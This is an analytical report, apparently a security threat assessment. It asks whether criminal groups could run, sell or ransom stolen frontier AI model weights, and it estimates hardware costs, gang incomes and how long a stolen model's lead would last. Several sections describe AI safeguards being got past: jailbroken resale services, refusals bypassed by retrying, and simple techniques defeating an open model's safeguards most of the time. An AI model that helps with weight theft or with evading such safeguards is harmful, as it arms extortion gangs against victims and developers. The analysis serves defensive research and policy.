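An engineer who had only K3's weights could work out part of the calculation from the names and sizes of the tables of weights, including the number of layers and the 896 experts. The sizes would not show that the router picks 16 experts for each token, or which mathematical function each expert applies between its tables. K3's function is unusual, so the engines' existing code for experts did not work with it.

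Most wrong guesses would produce gibberish, so the engineer would know to try again. Subtle mistakes are more dangerous. SGLang's developers once used a slightly wrong formula in their speculative decoding code, and every answer still looked correct while the model's internal memory gradually drifted from its proper values. They found the error because they had a correct version to compare with. Moonshot gives hosting companies tests to check that they run its models correctly. A thief could compare a released model's answers with those of the official service, but would have no such reference for an unreleased model.

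The tokeniser lists the piece of text that each of the model's input and output numbers represents. K3's has 163,840 entries. Without it, a group could run the model but could not convert text into input numbers or output numbers back into text. This may be a small obstacle, because the file is tiny and OpenAI, for example, has published the tokenisers of several closed models. The prompt format could cause more trouble. K3 expects special markers around instructions, reasoning and tool requests. Even with Moonshot's help, vLLM's developers found that K3 occasionally produced tool requests their software could not read.

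The stolen weights might also be set up for different chips from the ones the group has. Google runs its models mainly on its own processors, called TPUs, which it does not sell on the open market as NVIDIA does its GPUs. An engineer can convert the weights for another chip, but code written for TPUs will not run on GPUs without substantial changes. The H200 user's experience suggests that even a mismatch between two generations of NVIDIA GPUs can cause serious problems.

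### How quickly outsiders have managed it

The best evidence that these obstacles can be overcome comes from Mixtral, an early mixture-of-experts model. Mistral posted a download link on 8 December 2023 without any explanation and published a description three days later (Willison, 2023, *Mixtral of experts*). Outsiders soon wrote their own code to run it. DiscoResearch's *Mixtral 7b 8 Expert* built on another outsider's early version and scored 71.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. *MixtralKit*, another unofficial version, scored 71.3%. The similar scores suggest that both versions did the calculation correctly.

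But Mixtral was an easy case. Anyone could read the number of experts and the maximum text length from the name of the download. The weights took up 87 GB, so a researcher could test a guess on a single node. Mistral had also already published code for a smaller, related model, and *mixtral inference*, a third unofficial version, was largely adapted from it. K3 had much less in common with its predecessor, and several companies had to work with its developer to support it. A closed frontier model could resemble either case, and outsiders can't tell which in advance.

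The enthusiasts who worked on Mixtral also did so in public, where anyone could correct a mistake. A gang could discuss its problems only with a few trusted people, although AI coding agents could now do some of the work. But it would have no launch date to meet, and it could do without the speed and the features for large services that took much of the effort on K3.

If the thief also takes the developer's inference code, most of this reconstruction is unnecessary. The code would contain the exact calculations, and the tokeniser and prompt format would probably be with it. Banerjee's argument about other stolen secrets implies that a deep break-in would probably yield this code too, and an insider on the right team would know where to find it. The code might still depend on the developer's internal storage, scheduling software and networks, which would be harder to copy.

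If the code was written for NVIDIA GPUs, the thief's engineer would have a harder job than the H200 user did, with no second engine to fall back on and nobody outside the group to fix bugs. If it was written for TPUs, the engineer would have a precise description to translate and could aim for a version that was slow but gave correct answers. No public case shows how long either would take. The Mixtral case suggests days for a simple design closely related to a published one, and the K3 case suggests at least weeks for an unfamiliar design. A group that bought the weights without the code would have to solve much of the problem before it could even check that the files were genuine.

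## Which criminal groups have the engineers and the money

The user who got Kimi K3 running on sixteen H200s already had the machines and knew how to manage a cluster, and a criminal group would need both. The richest groups show little sign of having the right skills. There is also little evidence of how much the groups with the most relevant skills earn.

### Lone sellers of "hacker AI"

Lone sellers earn too little to buy data-centre hardware. Known payments to WormGPT came to $28,325 in under two months. The service whose source code leaked in 2026 had about 200 paying customers, so even at the market's top price of $700 each, it would have taken in only $140,000. That would buy the four Mac Studios that ran a compressed K3, but not the second-hand GPUs, which one enthusiast priced at $350,000 or more.

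Their products also require little engineering. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Xanthorox included the free programs Crush and Hexstrike AI, connected to public models such as Google's Gemini. Crush is a coding assistant, and Hexstrike lets a model operate security-testing tools. Connecting these programs to the models takes some programming, but someone else runs the models.

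This market is growing quickly. The security company Halcyon counted 38 posts about AI tools on criminal forums and channels in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026, according to CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026). The largest and cheapest category was jailbroken or stolen AI services, which a seller can offer without owning a GPU. Some sellers have poor security. Rivals stole the credentials of one WormGPT service and posted them on the forum that had sold access to it. A seller who can't protect credentials would have trouble keeping a stolen frontier model away from other criminals.

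### Ransomware operations

Ransomware victims paid about $820 million in 2025, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Chainalysis adds up the payments to accounts it has identified as the gangs', so its total for a year rises as it identifies more accounts. Its 2024 total rose from $813 million to $892 million, and The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* (2026) gives an expected final figure of $900 million for 2025. The 8% fall reported in SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) seems to compare the early count for 2025 with the updated count for 2024, whereas the early counts for the two years are almost equal.

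A single group's income is harder to establish. Rapid7 estimates that Qilin, one of the largest groups, made $193 million between July 2025 and March 2026, according to ITPro's *Ransomware group profits are rising faster than FTSE 350 firms* (2026). Rapid7 based the estimate on average payments and payment rates from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, not on traced payments.

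Rapid7's *The 2024 Ransomware Landscape* (2025) sets out an earlier version of the method:

income = victims named on the gang's website × share who pay × typical payment

Rapid7 assumed then that 32% of victims paid, and used a median payment of $200,000. The average payment was $479,237. Rapid7 counted 357 Qilin posts in the first quarter of 2026. If 32% of those victims paid the average amount, the posts would be worth about $55 million, or $164 million over nine months at the same pace. That is fairly close to $193 million, so Rapid7 seems to still use roughly this method.

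The $193 million is probably too high. Rapid7 puts the income of all ransomware groups at $529 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 39% from a year earlier. That implies about $381 million for the first quarter of 2025, nearly half of what Chainalysis traced for the whole year. Gangs also tend to name victims who have refused to pay, so applying an ordinary payment rate to the list is questionable. Market share gives a lower estimate. The security company Check Point puts Qilin's share at around 16%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Qilin Dominates Ransomware Market Amid Growing Cybercrime Consolidation* (2026). Sixteen per cent of Chainalysis' annual total, scaled to nine months, would be about $100 million.

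Qilin's operators don't keep all of this. They supply the malware and the website to affiliates, who carry out the attacks. Affiliates in this business commonly keep about 80% of each ransom, which would leave the operators with between $20 million and $39 million. Even the lower figure is many times the $1 million to $1.5 million that one enthusiast estimated new hardware to run K3 would cost.

Most gangs are much poorer. Chainalysis found that only 28% of victims paid in 2025 and that the median payment was $59,565. At those rates, a gang would need to attack about 60 victims to take in $1 million, before paying affiliates or money launderers. Rankings also change quickly. Rapid7 estimated that The Gentlemen made $52 million while Qilin made $193 million. The Gentlemen then claimed more victims than Qilin between March and May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Gentlemen Overtakes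 Qilin as Most Prolific Ransomware Threat* (2026).

The larger groups employ technical staff. Chats leaked from the Conti gang in 2022 showed that it had salaried programmers, testers and system administrators, and the gang found some of its recruits through ordinary job sites. But ransomware groups also buy many of the skills they need. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in 2025 to initial access brokers, who break into companies and sell the way in. The average price of such access has fallen to $439. A gang used to buying skills this cheaply would probably look for a ready-made model server to buy before trying to build one.

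The gangs' known computing experience is mostly with websites and storage, such as Black Basta's network of about 200 ordinary servers. ITPro notes that gangs can quickly rebuild their leak sites and negotiation portals after a police raid. That experience would help them run a paid AI service that keeps losing its servers, but it wouldn't teach them how to connect sixteen GPUs.

### Thieves of cloud accounts and software

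TeamPCP, which Google also calls UNC6780, attacks companies through software they trust. Since March 2026, it has been planting malicious code in free components that programmers download from public libraries such as PyPI, npm and Docker Hub to use in their products. One of these components was LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to send requests to language models.

The group also hides a credential-stealing program in folders belonging to AI coding assistants, where it looks like ordinary clutter, according to SiliconANGLE. Techzine's *Google* (2026) adds that the program steals tokens from developers' automated build systems. The group can use these tokens to publish malicious packages that carry a valid certificate of how they were built.

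These skills overlap with those needed to serve a model. vLLM is available as a PyPI package and a Docker image, and a gateway such as LiteLLM can sit in front of it. People who can poison such tools without breaking them presumably know how to install them. That doesn't show that TeamPCP could keep a large model running, and the group's size and income are unknown. Google Threat Intelligence Group links TeamPCP's attacks to attempts at extortion and ransomware, and TeamPCP has also offered stolen Mistral code for sale.

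Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes similar skills among suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One French-speaking operator used ten machines in Amazon's cloud to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys. Each machine could work alone, so managing them was little preparation for running K3. The operator also carelessly left a server address and several access tokens exposed. In another break-in, an affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. Someone with that control could try to start GPU machines at the victim's expense.

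Another case in Anthropic's report is better evidence of motive. A Russian-speaking criminal or group, which Anthropic calls GTG-50020, had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from one victim. It then attacked about thirty companies in the AI industry in four days. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. GTG-50020 wanted access to the model rather than its weights, but at least one profit-seeking criminal evidently wants a model that ordinary resellers cannot supply.

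### Scam compounds

Scam compounds are guarded sites, many of them in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, where workers befriend strangers online and persuade them to put money into fake investments. Many of the workers are there against their will. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the founder of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running a network of such compounds. They also filed a claim to 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced-Labor Scam Compounds* describes the bitcoin as proceeds and instruments of the fraud.

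Prosecutors say the business generated up to $30 million a day at its peak, according to Fox Business' *Billions in bitcoin seized by DOJ from massive 'pig butchering' crypto scam*. At that rate, it would have matched a year of the world's traced ransomware payments in 27 days. This is an allegation about one exceptional company's best days, and the seizure shows that such a fortune can disappear suddenly. But a business with a hundredth of that daily income would still take in about $110 million a year. It could move the money through Chinese-language laundering networks, which handled $16.1 billion of illicit cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026).

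Prince Group allegedly ran phone farms, which are rooms full of mobile phones that operate fake accounts in bulk (Faegre Drinker, *Pig Butchering, Phone Farms, and a $15 Billion Forfeiture*, 2025). Prosecutors described two sites with 1,250 phones, which controlled some 76,000 social media accounts. They also allege that the group put criminal proceeds into bitcoin mining, including LuBian, which was for a time one of the largest mining operations in the world.

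Some of that mining experience would help a group run a large model. A big mining site needs cheap electricity, cooling, a supply of hardware and technicians who replace failed machines. A modern bitcoin miner draws about 3.5 kilowatts, so the power a thousand of them use could run 250 B300 nodes, ignoring the extra cooling. Several legitimate mining companies have moved into AI hosting because they already had the sites and the power.

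The mining machines could not run a language model because their chips can perform only the calculation that bitcoin requires. Each machine also works alone over an ordinary internet connection, while K3's GPUs all depend on one another. So a mining technician might know how to power and cool a B300 node without ever having set up a fast network or an inference engine. LuBian's owners may not even have needed to run their mining operation well. Prosecutors say its purpose was to produce clean bitcoin, which would be worth paying extra for.

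A business of this kind could put a model to use. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, the studio used over 4,700 invented characters to exchange messages with at least 25,000 users, sending about 2.36 million. Its work was similar to a scam compound's, though it was not one. If the average message was 50 tokens long, Claude was generating just under 100 tokens per second, which one B300 node could handle. The node would also have to process the incoming conversations and handle peak hours. Despite this steady demand, the studio got access to Claude through resellers.

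### Hiring a machine-learning engineer

An advert for a machine-learning engineer on a criminal forum would be weak evidence that a group had one, since the job may be a scam or may never attract a competent engineer. Working code or a running server would be much better evidence. The job title may not matter much, because a ransomware group's system administrator might have managed the H200 user's two fixes.

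Anthropic's report contains one example of proven work, though not by any of the four kinds of group. A small team of Russian freelancers trained a model to recognise targets for attack drones, and rented a GPU machine for model training. Eight of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to the team were used only for ordinary freelance jobs. So people with some of the right skills will take very dubious work alongside legitimate work, and a rich gang could look for them where any other customer would. Training a small image-recognition model is far easier than spreading K3 over sixteen GPUs, so a gang would have to choose its freelancers carefully. It would also have to trust them to keep quiet.

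### How far AI agents replace engineers

A gang that cannot hire an engineer might use an AI agent instead. The best-known example of criminals doing something like this is the six-hour theft of credentials described in Google's September report. The intruder first broke into a company's cloud systems, and investigators suspect the motive was money. AI agents then scanned for credentials and collected them, following playbook files prepared in advance. The agents handled errors and switched internet addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses.

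The ability to fix faults is what matters for running a model, since the H200 user had to get past one fault after another. But somebody had to prepare the playbooks and get into the victim's systems first. Google said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target. An espionage group with alleged links to China had tried but not managed to build an automated system for the early stages of a break-in.

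Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion from its own cases: "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." Its best example is a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who breaks into computers for political reasons) who worked alone and ran the campaign on stolen API keys. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 target organisations and built a search engine containing tens of millions of records of stolen personal data. Anthropic also found that the ShinyHunters affiliates often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the model.

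Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical. The report does not establish how skilled the hacktivist was at the start, so it's hard to know how much the model added. People still made the decisions they cared about most, such as which targets to attack and how to make money from the results.

AI-written code can also be sophisticated and still contain obvious mistakes. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that criminals had probably used a model to discover and exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The exploit could get past two-factor authentication, but its notes included a severity score the model had made up.

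Breaking into networks also tolerates more failure than serving a model does. An attacker who gets into 14 of 42 organisations has had a successful campaign, whereas a model server that gives wrong answers two times out of three is useless.

### Using one model to deploy another

The most useful test would give an agent K3's files, two empty nodes and no human help, then measure how long it took to get correct answers. In the nearest real case, according to Anthropic, a consultant in Bamako, Mali, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a surveillance system that covered about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran entirely on the customer's premises with local models, and it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

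So one person with a subscription to a closed model can build a large system that runs on other models. But the consultant was working for a state intelligence service, which could presumably pay for the hardware and provide access to the phone networks. Anthropic does not give the size of the local models, and a small model would need only one GPU.

Professional developers also use Claude for related work. Anthropic says that Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure for developing models. Alibaba's engineers were already experts, so the case shows that Claude can be useful to experts but not that it can replace them.

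A criminal group could get the same kind of help. Installing an inference engine is routine work for thousands of companies, so a commercial model would be unlikely to refuse. Asking the developer's own model about stolen weights would be risky, because the developer might recognise its own file names or code. An open-weight model on the group's own machines would avoid that risk. The group could set up K3 from public instructions and have it work on the stolen model, but if the two were about the same size, they would not fit on the same B300 node, so a smaller assistant might be more practical.

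Agents should do best with faults that stop a model from starting, because they can easily tell whether a change has worked. K3 took 13 minutes to start on the H200s, so an agent working day and night could try about 110 settings a day. A bug deep inside the engine would be harder to fix, and a subtle mistake in a reconstructed model would be hardest, because an agent might be no better than a person at noticing it.

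Agents cannot supply GPUs, though. As they get better at this work, the differences between criminal groups will depend more on money and access to machines.

The table rates each kind of group's ability to run a stolen model, whether or not it would want to. The ratings are judgements, and assume a model about the size of K3, weights that come with working code, and some help from AI agents. "Likely" means a group would probably succeed within a few months if it tried. A paid service means reliable access for hundreds of customers.

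| Kind of group | Private use | Paid service |
|---|---|---|
| Lone sellers of "hacker AI" | **Unlikely at full speed, possible on home computers.** The leaked service took in at most about $140,000 by the estimate above, and Xanthorox ran on other companies' models. | **Very unlikely.** They have no money for spare machines, and some cannot even protect their own credentials. |
| Largest ransomware operations | **Likely.** Qilin's operators may have kept $20 million to $39 million in nine months, and large gangs have employed programmers and administrators. | **Possible.** They already support affiliates and rebuild websites after raids, but their known servers are ordinary ones. |
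| Cloud and supply-chain thieves | **Possible, perhaps only for short periods.** They know cloud systems and AI software well, and another attacker has already started GPU machines on a victim's account. Their income is mostly unknown. | **Unlikely.** A hijacked node lasts only until its owner notices, and there is no evidence that they could pay for a replacement. |
| Large scam-compound businesses | **Likely, if they hire an engineer.** Prosecutors allege income of up to $30 million a day for one of them, and mining gives experience with power and cooling. | **Possible.** They could afford spare nodes, but mining and phone farms are poor preparation for keeping a model running across many GPUs. |

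## What running stolen weights would cost and earn

The largest ransomware operations could afford to run a model the size of Kimi K3. It is less clear whether a stolen model would earn back its running costs, because criminals can already get good models for very little money. This reference's own calculations, below, start from one user's setup, which ran K3 on sixteen H200s at 147 tokens per second with 54 requests at once.

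### A day's rent and a day's tokens

The cost of output from rented GPUs is:

cost per million tokens = (GPUs × hourly rent) ÷ (tokens per second × 0.0036)

The 0.0036 converts tokens per second into millions of tokens per hour.

Thunder Compute, a company that rents out GPUs, charged $3.20 an hour for an H100 in October 2026. An H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory and usually costs more, so $3.20 is probably a low estimate of its price. At that rate, sixteen H200s would cost $1,229 a day. Running continuously, they would produce about 12.7 million tokens a day, at a cost of $97 per million.

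Moonshot AI's standard price for K3's output is $15 per million tokens. A gang running K3 on its own sixteen H200s would pay more than six times that. Kimi's *Model Pricing*, Moonshot's price page, lists a 40% discount for large jobs that can wait, which lowers the price to $9. Doubleword's K3 page lists output at $7.50 for customers who can wait up to a day.

Stolen access is even cheaper. The largest discount Google's researchers found, 97%, would reduce a $15 price to 45 cents. That discount was for closed models, not K3, but even ten times that price, $4.50, would be less than 5% of $97.

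These figures cover only output. A long automated job consists mostly of input, and much of that is text the model has already processed, for which Moonshot charges as little as 30 cents per million tokens. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, put the cost of a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or about 85 cents per million. The same number of tokens cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even at full price, a serious attempt at an attack can therefore cost a gang far less than renting sixteen H200s for a day.

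### Which assumption matters most

The next table shows variations on the starting calculation. The $6.40 rent for a B300 is an assumption, set at twice the rent for an H100.

| Set-up | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| 16 H200s at $3.20 an hour, 54 requests at once | $97 |
| The same at $2 an hour | $61 |
| The same at $6 an hour | $182 |
| A model twice as large on 32 H200s, at the same speed | $194 |
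| 16 B300s at $6.40 an hour, well tuned, 64 users | $24 |
| 16 H200s at $3.20, one request at a time, all day | $847 |
| 16 H200s at $3.20, one million tokens a day | $1,229 |

The B300 row uses the 1,163 tokens per second that umans.ai got from two nodes. Newer machines and better software cut the cost to a quarter, even though the rent is twice as high. To match Moonshot's standard price, though, the gang would have to rent each B300 for about $3.90 an hour, not much more than Thunder Compute charges for an H100.

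The cost of each token depends more on how heavily the machines are used than on anything else in the table. A small crew might need only a million tokens a day, which would leave the H200s idle more than 90% of the time. The crew would pay $1,229 a day for output that Moonshot sells for $15.

A criminal group might reasonably ignore the cost per token and look at the total bill. Renting sixteen H200s costs about $37,000 a month, excluding an engineer's pay, a spare copy of the model and any premium for renting under a false name. Second-hand GPUs would cost $350,000, or about nine and a half months' rent, so a group that expected its model to be out of date within six months would do better to rent.

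Four Mac Studios would cost $64,000 in total, as much as renting the H200s for 52 days. If the Macs ran the compressed K3 continuously for a year, their output would cost about $138 per million tokens before electricity, compared with $847 on the H200s handling one request at a time. The Macs are therefore cheaper for a crew that wants one long job done at a time and can accept some loss of quality from compression.

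Hijacked GPUs cost the intruder almost nothing, because the victim pays. According to IT之家, Hultquist thinks this is a particularly good time for intruders to hide in company systems, because many companies are still working out how much AI they need and a sudden jump in computing use may look normal. He also pointed out that criminals who get AI this cheaply have an economic advantage over defenders who pay full price.

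### Could a paid service cover its rent?

A service charging $60 a month, the price of one gateway in Google's investigation, would need about 614 subscribers to pay for sixteen H200s. The service whose source code leaked in 2026 had about 200 paying customers. If all 614 subscribers shared the capacity equally, each would get about 21,000 tokens a day, enough for a chatbot but very little for an automated agent.

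With the well-tuned B300s, the service would need twice as many subscribers but could give each about 82,000 tokens a day. Either way, it would have to charge more than gateways whose victims pay for the computing, and offer something those gateways could not.

### What the cheaper routes lack

| Route | Output cost per million tokens | Who can monitor or stop the use | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen access | About $0.45 at 97% off a $15 price | The developer or cloud provider | The strongest released models, with safeguards |
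| K3 from a hosting company | $7.50 to $15 | The hosting company | Open-weight, with weak safeguards |
| K3 on rented GPUs | About $97 on busy H200s | The GPU provider can switch it off but would not normally see prompts | Open-weight, with removable safeguards |
| Stolen weights on rented GPUs | About the same for a model of K3's size and speed | As for K3 on rented GPUs | Closed and possibly unreleased, with removable safeguards |

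A gang can escape monitoring, bans and refusals by running an open-weight model on its own machines, so it doesn't need to steal a model for that. Some open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone removes them. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by trying again.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and benefits if customers distrust its free competitors. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn acknowledged that motive but still thought Anthropic was right.

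Stolen access gives criminals stronger models, but the developer's safeguards and bans still apply, even if they did not stop the hacktivist in Anthropic's report. Only stolen weights would let criminals use a closed model's abilities as freely as they can use an open model.

A joint assessment of K3 by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) gives some idea of what that combination was worth in July 2026. They compared K3 with the leading American models after turning off the American models' safeguards, which made those models close to what a thief would have had. They gave each model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and asked it to develop attacks. The strongest closed models achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did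 not achieve it on any.

The gap was smaller on a simulated company network. The strongest closed models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps, and K3 completed 17. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route through it, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-run company. But a gang choosing between K3 and a stolen American model in July would have had good reason to prefer the stolen one.

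### How long the advantage lasts

Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general ability. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI put the lag on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

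*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, estimates a gap at the upper end of AISI's range. The estimate uses GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index. Barry and AISI used different tests, so the two estimates don't show that the gap grew between July and October.

All these estimates compare today's best open-weight model with older closed models, so they don't show how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. AISI made this point about two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose gains in cyber ability were among the largest it had ever measured. It would not predict whether open-weight models would make similar gains.

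GLM-5.3 closed at least part of the gap with Anthropic's Mythos 5 within months. On ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the best open-weight models improved quickly. UK AISI and CAISI gave GLM-5.2 24% and K3 32%. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, 84.5% to 83.8%. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in mid-August that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety.

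Z.ai ran its own tests, so its scores may not be comparable with the two institutes' scores. Even so, a leading American model stolen in July would probably have lost much of its advantage by September, especially in finding flaws. Its advantage in turning flaws into working attacks would have lasted longer.

A thief also needs time to get the model running. In months, the useful period is roughly:

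useful lead = lag of open-weight models + time from theft to release − time to get the model running

Suppose a gang steals a model on the day of its release and needs a month to get it running. If downloadable models take four months from release to catch up, the gang has a better model than it could download for three months. Renting sixteen H200s for that period would cost about $111,000. If the gang steals the model three months before release, the lead doubles to six months and the rent rises to about $221,000. If it steals the model three months after release, it has no lead, because downloadable models catch up by the time it gets the stolen one running.

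The thief also has only the version that was stolen, while customers of a stolen-access gateway get the developer's next model as soon as it comes out. The stolen copy may therefore fall behind the models sold through gateways before it falls behind the free ones.

### What free weights can already do

The value of a lead also depends on what it adds to the attacks free models already make possible. When a software company fixes a security flaw in an open-source program, the fix often appears in public code before users receive the update. An attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack people still running the old version.

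*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. The model produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page, and took less than two days and about $1,000 of computing to produce. No company that supplied access to the model refused the requests, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise.

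The full cost was higher. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including on early experiments and a realistic test environment, and a criminal would have to do some of the same preparation. The attacks on the newest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed after the researchers reported it.

Closed models had shown related abilities earlier. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it turned eight into attacks that could run code. GLM-5.3's six successes out of six don't show that it is the better model, because its test was easier. It could look for the most promising fix in each version and only had to read a file, whereas Anthropic counted every fix separately and required control over what the computer ran.

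The researchers spent around another $100,000 trying to break into Chrome with GLM-5.3 and failed. A stronger stolen model might have succeeded, which would give a gang that wanted to attack Chrome's users a reason to run one. But the researchers warned that better prompts or a more capable open-weight model might also succeed, and mentioned Kimi K3.1 Pro as a candidate. Moonshot published that model's weights within about a week.

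### When a few months could be worth the rent

A stolen model is most valuable to a thief who has it before defenders do. After getting early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Most security bugs are not enough for an attack on their own, but a gang with the same model a few months earlier could have searched for the useful ones before Mozilla knew they existed.

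Once defenders also have the model, they start fixing the vulnerabilities that a criminal could use it to find. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations to which Anthropic gave early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A thief who took Mythos Preview after that work began would have found fewer flaws to exploit. An unreleased model is therefore much more valuable to a criminal than one already on sale, which may be why GTG-50020 tried so hard to reach one.

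A stolen model that found one good software flaw could earn a criminal group many times what the hardware costs. In 2023 the Clop gang, without a frontier model, used a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a file transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. Coveware estimated that Clop would earn $75 million to $100 million. At the lower figure, that would cover the rent on sixteen H200s for more than 160 years.

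Most extortion doesn't need such a flaw. Initial access brokers charge an average of $439 for a way into a company, so a day's rent on the H200s would buy access to almost three companies. If 28% of victims pay and a typical payment is about $60,000, an average victim brings in roughly $17,000. A gang would then need two or three extra victims a month to cover the rent. A rich gang could easily take that risk, but the rent would be worthwhile only if the stolen model brought in victims that the gang could not reach with bought passwords and a free model.

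A gang like Clop, which looks for flaws in widely used software, has the most to gain. It could use a few months' lead to attack many companies before anyone fixed the flaw, and it would need the model only for its own small team. An ordinary ransomware affiliate would probably earn more by spending the $37,000 a month on access to more companies.

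## Selling, ransoming or leaking the weights instead

A gang that would gain little from running a stolen model might still make money from the weights. It could sell copies, give the weights to somebody with GPUs in return for a share of what customers pay for access, or demand a ransom from the developer. It could also publish the weights, either to punish a developer that refuses to pay or because it wants everyone to have them. The gang would not need its own GPUs for any of these options.

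There is no public case of a criminal trying to sell, ransom or leak the weights of a closed frontier model. Criminals have tried all three with other AI property, mostly source code and small specialised models, and have usually earned very little.

### The Mistral files

In May 2026, TeamPCP, the group that plants credential-stealing code in free software, offered about 450 of Mistral's internal repositories (folders of code and related files) for $25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the price was negotiable, that only one buyer would get the files, and that TeamPCP invited Mistral to be that buyer. The group said it would publish the files for free if nobody bought them within a week.

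The archive almost certainly contained no large model. It was about 5 gigabytes, enough for ten billion weights at 4 bits each, or 1% of a trillion-weight model. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* lists project names including "mistral-inference-internal", "website-v3" and "pfizer-rfp-2025", which look like ordinary code and business files. TeamPCP posted no samples. If the files were genuine, the inference code would have been most useful to someone who already had unpublished Mistral weights and needed to run them.

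Mistral played down the loss. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces the incident to one developer's device and reports no effect on the company's infrastructure. The company also told reporters the files did not come from its core code repositories.

It is unclear how the sale ended, and no buyer is publicly known. On 17 September, somebody posted a new advertisement on a criminal forum, titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code". Mistral denied that anyone had broken into its systems (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*). The code closely resembled the material from May (Amir, 2026, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*). If it was the same code, somebody was still trying to sell it four months after TeamPCP had promised it to a single buyer.

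TeamPCP also tried to sell GitHub's source code. The Hacker News (2026) reported that GitHub was investigating access to its internal repositories after the group listed them on a forum. Hackread gives the price as $95,000 for about 3,800 repositories, or about $25 each, compared with about $56 each for Mistral's.

The Google researcher Austin Larsen estimates that TeamPCP made only a few tens of thousands of dollars from its thefts (Mon Guide Finance, *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP*, 2026). Australian police say the group compromised more than a thousand organisations. In August they arrested two alleged members, aged 21 and 23 (Krebs, *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, 2026). One is charged with dealing with criminal proceeds of at least 100,000 Australian dollars (Martin, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking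 spree*, 2026). That is about 70,000 American dollars, which is compatible with Larsen's estimate. If Larsen is right, the group's total earnings would rent sixteen H200s for a month or two.

### Partners who keep the money

TeamPCP also gave other groups, including ShinyHunters, access to its stolen data in return for a percentage of the ransoms. ShinyHunters carried out its own extortion, did not pay TeamPCP a share and then publicly broke with it, according to Mon Guide Finance.

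An analyst from Google's Mandiant infiltrated the group in March and became one of about a dozen members of its internal chat, with access to the server that held the stolen credentials. Google warned Amazon, Microsoft and other providers so that they could cancel the credentials.

A thief who sold access to a stolen model through someone else's servers would face both dangers. The operator of a stolen-access gateway, for example, already has customers and a way to take payment. But the operator would need a full copy of the weights to serve the model, and after getting one would no longer need the thief. The thief could ask for payment up front, but would then be selling a copy, with the difficulties that involves.

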